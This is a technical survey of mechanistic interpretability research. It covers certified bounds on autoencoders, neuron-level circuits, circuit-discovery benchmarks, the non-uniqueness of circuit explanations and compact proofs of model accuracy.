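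In GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff certified an upper bound below 1 on the mismatch for the autoencoder at layer 1, but rewording a sentence changes the model's own residual stream by about that much. The upper bounds got worse in later layers and were generally worse for transcoders than for autoencoders. The lower bounds also rose, so the growing mismatch isn't just an artifact of conservative verification. Ladner and Althoff consider the later layers arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

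Including the verifier's bound in training cut the certified mismatch for the layer 6 autoencoder by about 90 per cent and reduced the average number of active features to 13.9. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay on the list if the text was reworded. They attribute this mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. The verifier can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region at each layer from sampled activations instead of carrying a guaranteed region forward from the prompt. A small bound at every layer would not certify a path from "Dallas" to "Austin", because errors can grow between layers.

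### Back to the neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. A circuit made of the model's own neurons needs no transcoder and no error nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the usual objection that such circuits would be too large. The other usual objection is that they would be too hard to read.

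The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that test subject-verb agreement. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are", while "The parent" should be followed by "is". Some sentences had another noun between the subject and its verb, such as "managers" in "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind of circuit, the researchers ranked the parts by estimated importance, kept the top ones, mean-ablated the rest and tested the result on new sentences.

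Two changes made neurons competitive with sparse autoencoders. The first was to use the activations between an MLP layer's two matrices as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the layer's final output, each of which mixes many neurons, and switching made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was a better way of estimating importance, using gradients from a version of the model with its nonlinear parts frozen. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the full model's performance almost perfectly, and removing them did nearly as much damage as ablating everything. About 100 were enough to control the choice of verb.

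This method also uses a simplified model, but only to decide which neurons to try. The final scores come from ablations in the original model, so the copy's errors can lead to a poor choice of neurons but can't make a poor circuit look good. The researchers also tested questions like the Dallas one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them. This is evidence for the middle step from a different model and different units. However, a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because each of its neurons may have several meanings.

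Goodfire's 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean* argues that many individual MLP neurons are already interpretable. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, discusses the essay's example of a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B answers the riddle with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. An attribution graph pointed to a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When Goodfire's researchers removed them, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24 per cent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 91 per cent.

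The random control is a good one and shows that the group matters, but it doesn't show whether four of the neurons, or four others, would have been enough. According to Yavuz, the essay doesn't report how the researchers chose the size of the group, what they replaced the activations with, or what smaller parts of the group do.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz's own study is a small single-author preprint that doesn't test Goodfire's neurons or the 32-billion-parameter model. Earlier work on small networks had shown that several different circuits can explain the same behaviour, and he wanted to know whether this also holds for neuron groups in pretrained language models. He used groups of 12 neurons, which have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so he could run every one.

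The first experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without containing the expected information. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose ablation hurt the answer most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin (the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one) by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The group's effect was nearly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The effect carried over to reworded questions, and zeroing the same neurons on ten new questions reduced the margin by 24 per cent.

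He then gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions. If they carried information about Paris, values from a question about another city should have disrupted the answer, but the margin hardly changed. The neurons' activations were nearly constant, typically 2.53 in size and varying by only about 0.12 between questions. Zero ablation had removed a fixed signal that the model needs for all these questions. Comparing the neurons with random ones couldn't reveal this, because that comparison tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others, not what they carry. Yavuz calls the swap a content-matched control.

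The second experiment used two-step questions like the Lion King riddle in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. He wrote 20, including one about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. Each model could answer nearly all the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. For each model, he kept the questions it answered correctly by a large enough margin, which left 10 or 11. He then ran the first step of each question alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and looked for 12 neurons whose activations from that run would most disturb the answer to the full question when patched in at the last token.

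| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Middle step overtakes the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Same, with random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that does this for the Lion King | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each do it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. Across the questions, the smallest sufficient subset ranged from one neuron to eight. When two subsets that share no neurons each change the answer, neither can be the only mechanism, and the list of 12 partly reflects how many neurons the researcher chose to select.

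Whether such alternatives exist also depends on how confident the model is, for reasons that may have little to do with its mechanism. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and the effects add up. If the margin is 2, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, so the 12 contain two separate groups that can each do it. If the margin is 3, it takes seven, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Yavuz found a similar pattern among the questions whose answer the full group changed. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this is a hypothesis still to be tested.

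These groups were more specific than those in the first experiment, with similar effects on rewordings of the same question and much weaker effects on other questions. But the content-matched control again gave a mixed result. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, about half as much as the matching values did, although the estimates are very uncertain. Some of the effect is therefore general disruption, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the middle step.

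The study has other limits. He drew only one random group for each question and changed activations only at the last token. He also selected neurons largely for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. He identified the separate subsets from the margin and did not check that the model would write the new answer. On the Lion King question, the four subsets he did check in Qwen all shared the same two neurons.

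The shift from "Scar" to "Simba" is also weaker evidence for a two-step computation than the shift from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Yavuz took the patched activations from a question whose answer is "Simba", so those activations may have directly caused the model to output "Simba". In the Dallas experiment, the researchers substituted California and the model gave its capital, so the second step still ran on the new input. The equivalent test for the riddle would be to replace Simba with another hero, such as Hamlet, and see whether the model names Claudius, who killed Hamlet's father.

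## Trying the tests where the answer is known

Goodfire compared its transcoder features with an earlier account of the greater-than circuit, but nobody knows for certain that the earlier account is right. To check whether a test of circuits works, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know, so they can see whether the true account passes and false ones fail. They can plant a circuit in a network themselves, or use a network so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass.

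### Planting a circuit

Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. The program must be written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks. The compiler sets every weight, so the true circuit is known.

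*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that compiled transformers look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, they have no superposition, and the program uses only a small part of the activations. A method for finding circuits could do well on them simply because they contain almost nothing outside the circuit.

InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to have known circuits. Training makes the same interchange intervention in a program and in the matching part of the network, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce any difference between the two outputs.

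This alone doesn't keep the rest of the network out of the computation. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, the researchers assign this step to node $n_1$, and the trained network has

$$n_1 = 3x + 2, \qquad n_2 = x, \qquad n_3 = -x, \qquad y = n_1 + n_2 + n_3$$

The output is always right, and so is the result of any swap at $n_1$. But if $x$ is 1 and $n_2$ is given the value it has when $x$ is 4, the output rises from 5 to 8. A discovery method that reported $n_2$ as important would be correct, but its answer would count as an error on the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in the unassigned parts during training and penalised any change in the answer. They trained each of their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation input.

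The collection has 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement circuits from RASP programs, and the other implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks. Parts outside the planted circuits can still add a constant that the network relies on. Mean-ablating those parts has no effect, but zeroing some of them changes the output.

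### How discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare several programs that search for circuits automatically. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, removing each edge in turn and leaving it out if the output hardly changes. Subnetwork probing trains an on-off switch for each node or edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running a separate experiment for each edge by estimating all the effects from gradients. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, an original input $x$ and an altered input $x'$, its score is

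$$\big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

where $a_u$ is the activation of $u$, $v_{\text{in}}$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the measure of the model's answer.

EAP's estimate can fail badly when a network isn't close to linear. Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, and patching raises $a$ from 0 to 3. Then $m$ changes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at $a = 0$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. A variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the change in $a$ and 1 for the rest, so the average is $\tfrac23$. Multiplying by the change in $a$ gives $3 \times \tfrac23 = 2$, the true effect.

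A common score for such methods is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a method scores three true edges at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and three false ones at 0.7, 0.1 and 0, it ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.78.

On the 16 main InterpBench models, ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing. A randomly chosen ACDC result was better about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons, which used hand-found circuits and a few compiled transformers, had found no clear difference between the two methods. ACDC also beat ordinary EAP and, by a smaller margin, edge-level subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and concluded that EAP-IG is as good. With only 16 models, however, their test could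 have missed a moderate difference.

The ranking may depend partly on how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained until every swap worked, and small gradients put methods like EAP at a disadvantage. They describe the benchmark as a worst case, meaning that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't give faithful results in a large language model. That is reasonable for methods that fail because a circuit is complicated, but a method that fails because of unusually small gradients might do better on an ordinary model.

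### A benchmark on ordinary language models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), moved the comparison to models already trained for other purposes. It used GPT-2 small and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the last two because researchers had hardly studied them, so existing methods were less likely to be tuned to them. Every question comes with a fixed altered version for patching, and the final scores use a private test set.

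In the circuit track, a method supplies circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges up to half. With $f(k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher when circuits do the task better, even if they outperform the model. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far circuits are from matching the model, so lower is better. If circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

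Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with less than 1 per cent of the edges, which a person might hope to read, make up 1 per cent of the range of sizes, and those with more than half the edges make up 50 per cent. If a method's circuits have zero faithfulness until they contain half the edges, and faithfulness then rises steadily to 1, its CMD is $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. Random circuits in GPT-2 small also score 0.75 on the indirect-object task. A good CMD therefore doesn't show that a method finds good small circuits.

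Only one model in MIB has a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained this extra transformer, using InterpBench's approach, to implement a circuit for the indirect-object task, and they score methods on it by AUROC. For every other combination of model and task, nobody knows the true circuit, and the score measures only faithfulness. Attribution methods and methods that train on-off switches did best in the circuit track.

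The causal-variable track starts from a proposed algorithm. Each method tries to find where a model stores one of the algorithm's variables, such as the country of a named city, and is scored with interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the raw entries of the activation vectors. The models in this track are also ordinary language models, so nobody knows the true answer.

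*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition on the benchmark. It includes scores on both kinds of model for several versions of EAP, which differ in the values they substitute when estimating an edge's importance.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
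|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, least damaging constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP, altered inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All the scores are for the indirect-object task. Every method did much better than chance, but the methods rank differently on the two kinds of score. EAP-IG over inputs had one of the best faithfulness scores and the lowest AUROC of the five. EAP with averages found the known circuit more accurately, but its circuits in GPT-2 were much less faithful. One reason may be that the faithfulness test substitutes activations from altered inputs, which favours methods that use the same substitution. With only one known circuit, these differences could also be particular to that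 model. Still, this is the benchmark's only direct check on whether faithful circuits are true ones, and it doesn't support using one score in place of the other.

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team combined the scores of several methods, and its best combination reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, which means that over the range of circuit sizes, its circuits favoured the right name about 2.4 times as strongly as the full model does. A second team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and got some of the best CMD scores. The third scored whole paths instead of edges, and got a CMD of 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, which is not far from random. Arad and colleagues list no AUROC for any of the new methods, so the results are evidence of progress in faithfulness but not in finding true circuits.

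Only one team entered the causal-variable track. It made large gains, partly by allowing non-linear maps between activations and variables. Unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network, so researchers should compare such gains with results from an untrained network.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

A planted circuit lets researchers check whether a method finds one true answer, but not how many other answers would pass the same test. To count them, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network to compute XOR and tested two common ways of explaining it. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

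The first way is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A computer ran every possible subset of the network in isolation and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, it went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 complete interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

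The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b), \qquad (a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

The two algorithms both compute XOR, but with different intermediate steps. The researchers searched for places in the network that match these steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

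The explanations disagree less than these counts suggest. Suppose one neuron carries $p = a \text{ OR } b$, another carries $q = a \text{ AND } b$, and the output neuron uses them to compute $a \text{ XOR } b$. We could label the output neuron "$p$ AND NOT $q$" or "$p$ XOR $q$". The two labels differ only when $p$ is 0 and $q$ is 1, and no input produces that combination. The search for interpretations still counts them separately. An intervention can distinguish them by setting $q$ to its value on the input (1, 1) while the rest of the network runs on (0, 0).

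Some of the algorithms in the full lists also differ only slightly. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found matches for four. Two of the four differ only in that each intermediate value is negated, so a neuron labelled "AND" in one is labelled "NOT AND" in the other. Such differences don't matter much to someone who wants to understand the network. But the two algorithms in the first experiment both passed the test, and this kind of relabelling can't turn one into the other.

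The researchers then repeated the search with many networks, varying the size and the training:

- Size. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm match.

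- Several tasks. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for their behaviour, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

- Longer training. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that matched. It had no clear effect on the number of circuits once the error was already low.

- Noise. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The algorithm-first results hardly changed.

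Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations. The larger counts are partly due to the larger number of candidates. The researchers searched only circuits that left out at least 30 per cent of the network, so the circuit counts are lower bounds.

These networks are far smaller than a language model and do much less. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have three neurons each. They concede that language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale should explain why.

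### Two circuits for Mary and John

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit after finding the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this mainly in GPT-2 small. Their method trains an on-off switch for each edge while minimising

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

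The first three terms reward a circuit that does the task, has few edges and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term penalises edges that an earlier circuit uses. Edges outside the circuit carry a value of zero.

One circuit for identifying indirect objects had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both gave the right name in every test sentence, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges in either circuit. The model has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other language tasks, pairs of accurate circuits shared between 5 and 11 per cent of their edges. The pattern was similar in a second model, Pythia-160M, though its circuits were less accurate.

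The circuits differ much less in their components than in their connections. The two indirect-object circuits share 64 per cent of the attention heads and other nodes that either one uses, and the two for docstrings share 93 per cent. The two circuits for a task therefore lead to fairly similar conclusions about which heads take part, but very different ones about how information passes between those heads.

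Chen and colleagues also argue that such circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike the backup heads that take over after an ablation. Their results make this doubtful. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46 per cent, about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The experiment shows that each circuit is sufficient by itself, but not that the intact model uses both.

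The choice of standard also affects how much the circuits agree. The researchers ran another discovery method, Edge Pruning, several times from different random starting points. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their edges when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. ACDC gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined the heads in each layer. This is a fault in the search and doesn't by itself show that the model has several mechanisms.

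### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched for the indirect-object circuit 20 times, with a penalty for reusing edges, and 11 edges still appeared in every result. This looks more like a shared core than the absence of one, although they stress how few edges were shared. Twenty random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90 per cent of the time.

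The researchers then reduced the 11 edges to three, and this smaller circuit gave the right name for 86.7 per cent of sentences. The three edges lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang's team had identified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no information from the text, so it probably attends equally to every token so far. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's score twice as much. If so, the circuit finds the right name by penalising repetition and skips the steps that direct the full model's attention to "Mary". The path is real, but it would give a misleading account of how the model normally answers.

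Chen and colleagues argue that even this core isn't necessary. When they banned all three edges, their method couldn't find a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the mixed sentences. It succeeded when they separated the sentences in which the right name comes first from those in which it comes second. But separating them makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can output the first name without detecting that the other is repeated.

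A model can also use several mechanisms for a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with different numbers of people. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit for one variant worked on the other, but not vice versa. For some indirect-object pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant. A circuit for the whole task may therefore combine parts that the model uses on different sentences, and two searches could combine them differently.

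The theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* supports a narrower conclusion than its title. It treats the effects of edges as additive. If there are more possible sets of edges than distinguishable outputs, two sets must give nearly the same output. The two circuits then agree with each other, but the proof has to assume that they also agree with the full model. The proof counts one edge per attention head or MLP layer, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ sets. Matching $D$ output numbers requires allowing for at least $2^D$ distinguishable outputs, so the counting argument can't apply if $D$ is 200, for example one logit difference on each of 200 sentences. The experiments divide the model more finely, which would raise this limit, but the argument still weakens as the circuits have to match more of the model's behaviour.

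### Whether one explanation has to win

Méloux and colleagues describe two responses to these results. Researchers could tighten the criteria until a single explanation survives, or accept several explanations if each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish between two research programmes, "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at practical safety tasks.

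The case for stricter criteria is that if two incompatible explanations pass the same test, the test gives no reason to believe one over the other. They may agree on every input tried so far and disagree on the next one. Stricter tests do eliminate some competing explanations. Interventions can rule out labels that fit only the normal activations, and circuits agree more when they have to match all of the model's probabilities. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving closer to full causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify each part it leaves out. Choosing the smallest explanation isn't enough, because several explanations still tied in their experiments, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

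Those who accept several explanations can reply that some differences have no practical consequences. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion using different underlying quantities, but they make the same predictions, so physicists can use either. A network may similarly support two descriptions that make the same predictions under every intervention people care about, and keeping only one would mean discarding useful knowledge. Wu and Geiger partly relied on this view when they replied to Makelov's team that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and manipulate the model. Many circuit searches are also so hard that finding a unique explanation may be impossible in practice.

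Under this position, a researcher can use a circuit to steer a model, monitor for a known kind of error or look for inputs that cause mistakes, and can check the result directly in each case. But the researcher can't use the circuit to conclude that the model lacks something. If an auditor finds a faithful circuit for loan decisions with no feature for gender, but another equally faithful circuit has one, the first circuit is no evidence that the model ignores gender. Similarly, deleting one circuit for a dangerous ability doesn't show that the ability is gone, because another circuit may still produce it.

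Under the stricter position, the auditor could draw such conclusions only after ruling out rival explanations and accounting for everything the explanation left out. Until then, the circuit would remain a hypothesis. The two positions therefore differ more over whether a circuit can support a claim about untested inputs than over steering, where the outcome can be tested. Sampling more inputs can make such a claim more plausible, but guaranteeing it requires an argument that covers every input.

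## Proofs and solver checks

The simplest way to prove a claim about every input is to run the network on all of them. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and a computer can try each one. With six numbers there are about 69 billion. A proof can cover that many inputs without checking each one if it uses the network's structure, so a correct account of that structure should make the proof shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test of circuit explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

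### From an explanation to a bound

Their proofs have two parts. One is a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once by a person, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy:

$$C(M) \le \mathrm{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of the given design}$$

Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The researcher uses the circuit explanation to design the program, but the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation just gives a low bound, and a bound of zero is vacuous because it is true of any network.

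Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length, measured by how much arithmetic the program does, and by its tightness, which is the proven lower bound on accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight bound but a very long proof. A lower bound of zero needs no arithmetic, because accuracy can't be negative, but it is uninformative for the same reason. A good explanation of the model should allow a short proof with a tight bound.

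The program has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Mean ablation sets an unexplained part to its average, whereas these proofs set it to whatever value hurts the model's performance most, which the researchers call pessimal ablation. Ordinary faithfulness scores are hard to compare because they depend on the choice of replacement values, and pessimal ablation removes that choice.

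### The largest of four numbers

The test case was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP layer. It reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. On the input 50, 30, 20, 10, nearly all the attention goes to 50. On 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only $3.4/(3.4+3)$, or about 53 per cent, so it narrowly beats 49 if the head copies 50 and 49 equally well.

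The first shortcut works because an attention head outputs a weighted average, so mixing several smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. If the model is correct on every simplified version of a sequence that keeps the largest and the last number and contains at most one other value, it is also correct on the original. There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations of three values, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent with about four million times less arithmetic than running every input.

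Still shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about the whole group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check simplified sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers as well | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how much a bound can depend on how its terms are grouped. Suppose a score is the sum of $f = y$ and $g = -y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ is either −0.1 or 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1. If the program minimises the two parts separately, it gets $0 + (-10.1) = -10.1$, because it lets $y$ be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. If it first moves $-y$, the average of $g$ over $z$, from the second part to the first, the $y$ terms cancel and the minimum is again −0.1.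 The researcher has to know that $g$ varies mainly with $y$ to see that this will help.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Some of the short proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the attended number. Although these proofs were the same length, they gave tighter bounds for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern. The relationship was moderate, but it is consistent with the bound measuring how well the explanation fits.

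### Why depth loosens the bounds

The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Approximating the whole table by a single pattern left only a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated the matrices one by one and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and they could prove only a trivial accuracy. They call these errors structureless noise, meaning that nobody has a description of them that is short enough to use in a proof and detailed enough to show that they don't reinforce one another.

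This happened inside a single layer, and more layers make the problem worse. Suppose each neuron takes input from 100 neurons in the previous layer with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and each of those activations may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the errors all add up, and the neuron's total is off by $100 \times 0.1 \times \varepsilon = 10\varepsilon$. After six such layers, the worst-case error is a million times $\varepsilon$. If the errors behaved like independent random numbers, they would mostly cancel and the typical error would stay near $\varepsilon$ at every layer, but a proof can't use that smaller estimate without showing that they do.

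Bounds also get looser because they don't account for how activations are related. In the earlier network, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $y = h_1 - h_2$, the output always lies between 0 and 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 3. But if we carry forward only the range of each neuron, which is 0 to 3 for $h_1$ and 0 to 2 for $h_2$, we can conclude only that $y$ lies between −2 and 3. Tracking the relation between $h_1$ and $h_2$ would fix this, but a large network has far too many such relations to track.

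The proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers mostly avoid this difficulty. These models have one layer, so each input to an attention head depends only on a token and its position, and the researchers can tabulate these inputs. In a second layer, a head's input depends on the whole text, so it can't be tabulated this way.

### Typical errors instead of the worst case

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could use heuristic arguments to consider a typical case instead of the worst case. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, which funded their project. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. In a heuristic argument, we treat quantities as unrelated until we have a reason to think otherwise, then revise the estimate to account for that reason. In the example with 100 weights, we would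 expect errors to stay near $\varepsilon$ unless the weights showed that the errors line up.

Such an estimate could also be useful where sampling fails. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake only when two features are active together, and each is active on one input in 10,000. If the features are independent, the mistake occurs on one input in 100 million. A sample of a million inputs would almost certainly contain no example, and couldn't distinguish that rate from one in ten million. A proof might be infeasible, but the heuristic estimate needs only the two frequencies and an account of how the features combine. If an analysis of the weights shows that both features depend on the same earlier neuron, the estimate has to go up.

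But the estimate can be wrong. A missed connection between two features could make it too low by a factor of thousands, and nothing in the calculation would show this. An estimate of how often errors line up on random inputs also gives little assurance when someone is searching for the inputs on which they do. Gross and colleagues didn't try the approach on their transformers, so their results don't show how much accuracy it would recover or how often its estimates would be too low.

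### Two accounts of how networks multiply permutations

Worst-case proofs have helped resolve a disagreement about small networks. The networks take two permutations (ways of reordering five items) and output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. There are 120 such permutations and therefore 14,400 pairs. The permutations form a group under this operation, which is called the group's multiplication.

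Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks turn permutations into matrices. A permutation of five items can be written as a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The trace of such a matrix, the sum of its diagonal, counts the items that stay in place. To score a candidate answer $c$ for the inputs $a$ and $b$, one can apply $a$ and $b$ and then undo $c$. If $c$ is right, every item ends up where it started and the trace is as large as possible. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does this with a 4-by-4 version of the matrices and a simpler signal for whether a permutation is odd or even.

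Their evidence looked strong. The encodings of the inputs used 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, and the two kinds of matrix require exactly 17. The two patterns that the theory predicts for the outputs accounted for 84.8 per cent of their variance, and keeping only those patterns lowered the test loss by 70 per cent. Ablations also supported the account.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setting and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons test simple facts about the answer, such as whether it moves item 1 to place 5. If the first permutation moves item 1 to place $p$, and the second moves whatever is in place $q$ to place 5, the combination moves item 1 to place 5 only if $p = q$. If the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and a neuron subtracts the value for $p$ from the value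 for $q$, the result is zero exactly when the fact is true. A ReLU also turns negative results into zero, but a second neuron with the opposite signs gives a positive output in those cases, so both neurons output zero only when the fact is true. Twenty-five facts of this kind identify any permutation of five items. The set of permutations that share such a fact is a coset.

Stander and colleagues also tested their account with causal experiments. They remarked that even in a setting this simple, it was very hard to do interpretability research and be confident in the conclusions.

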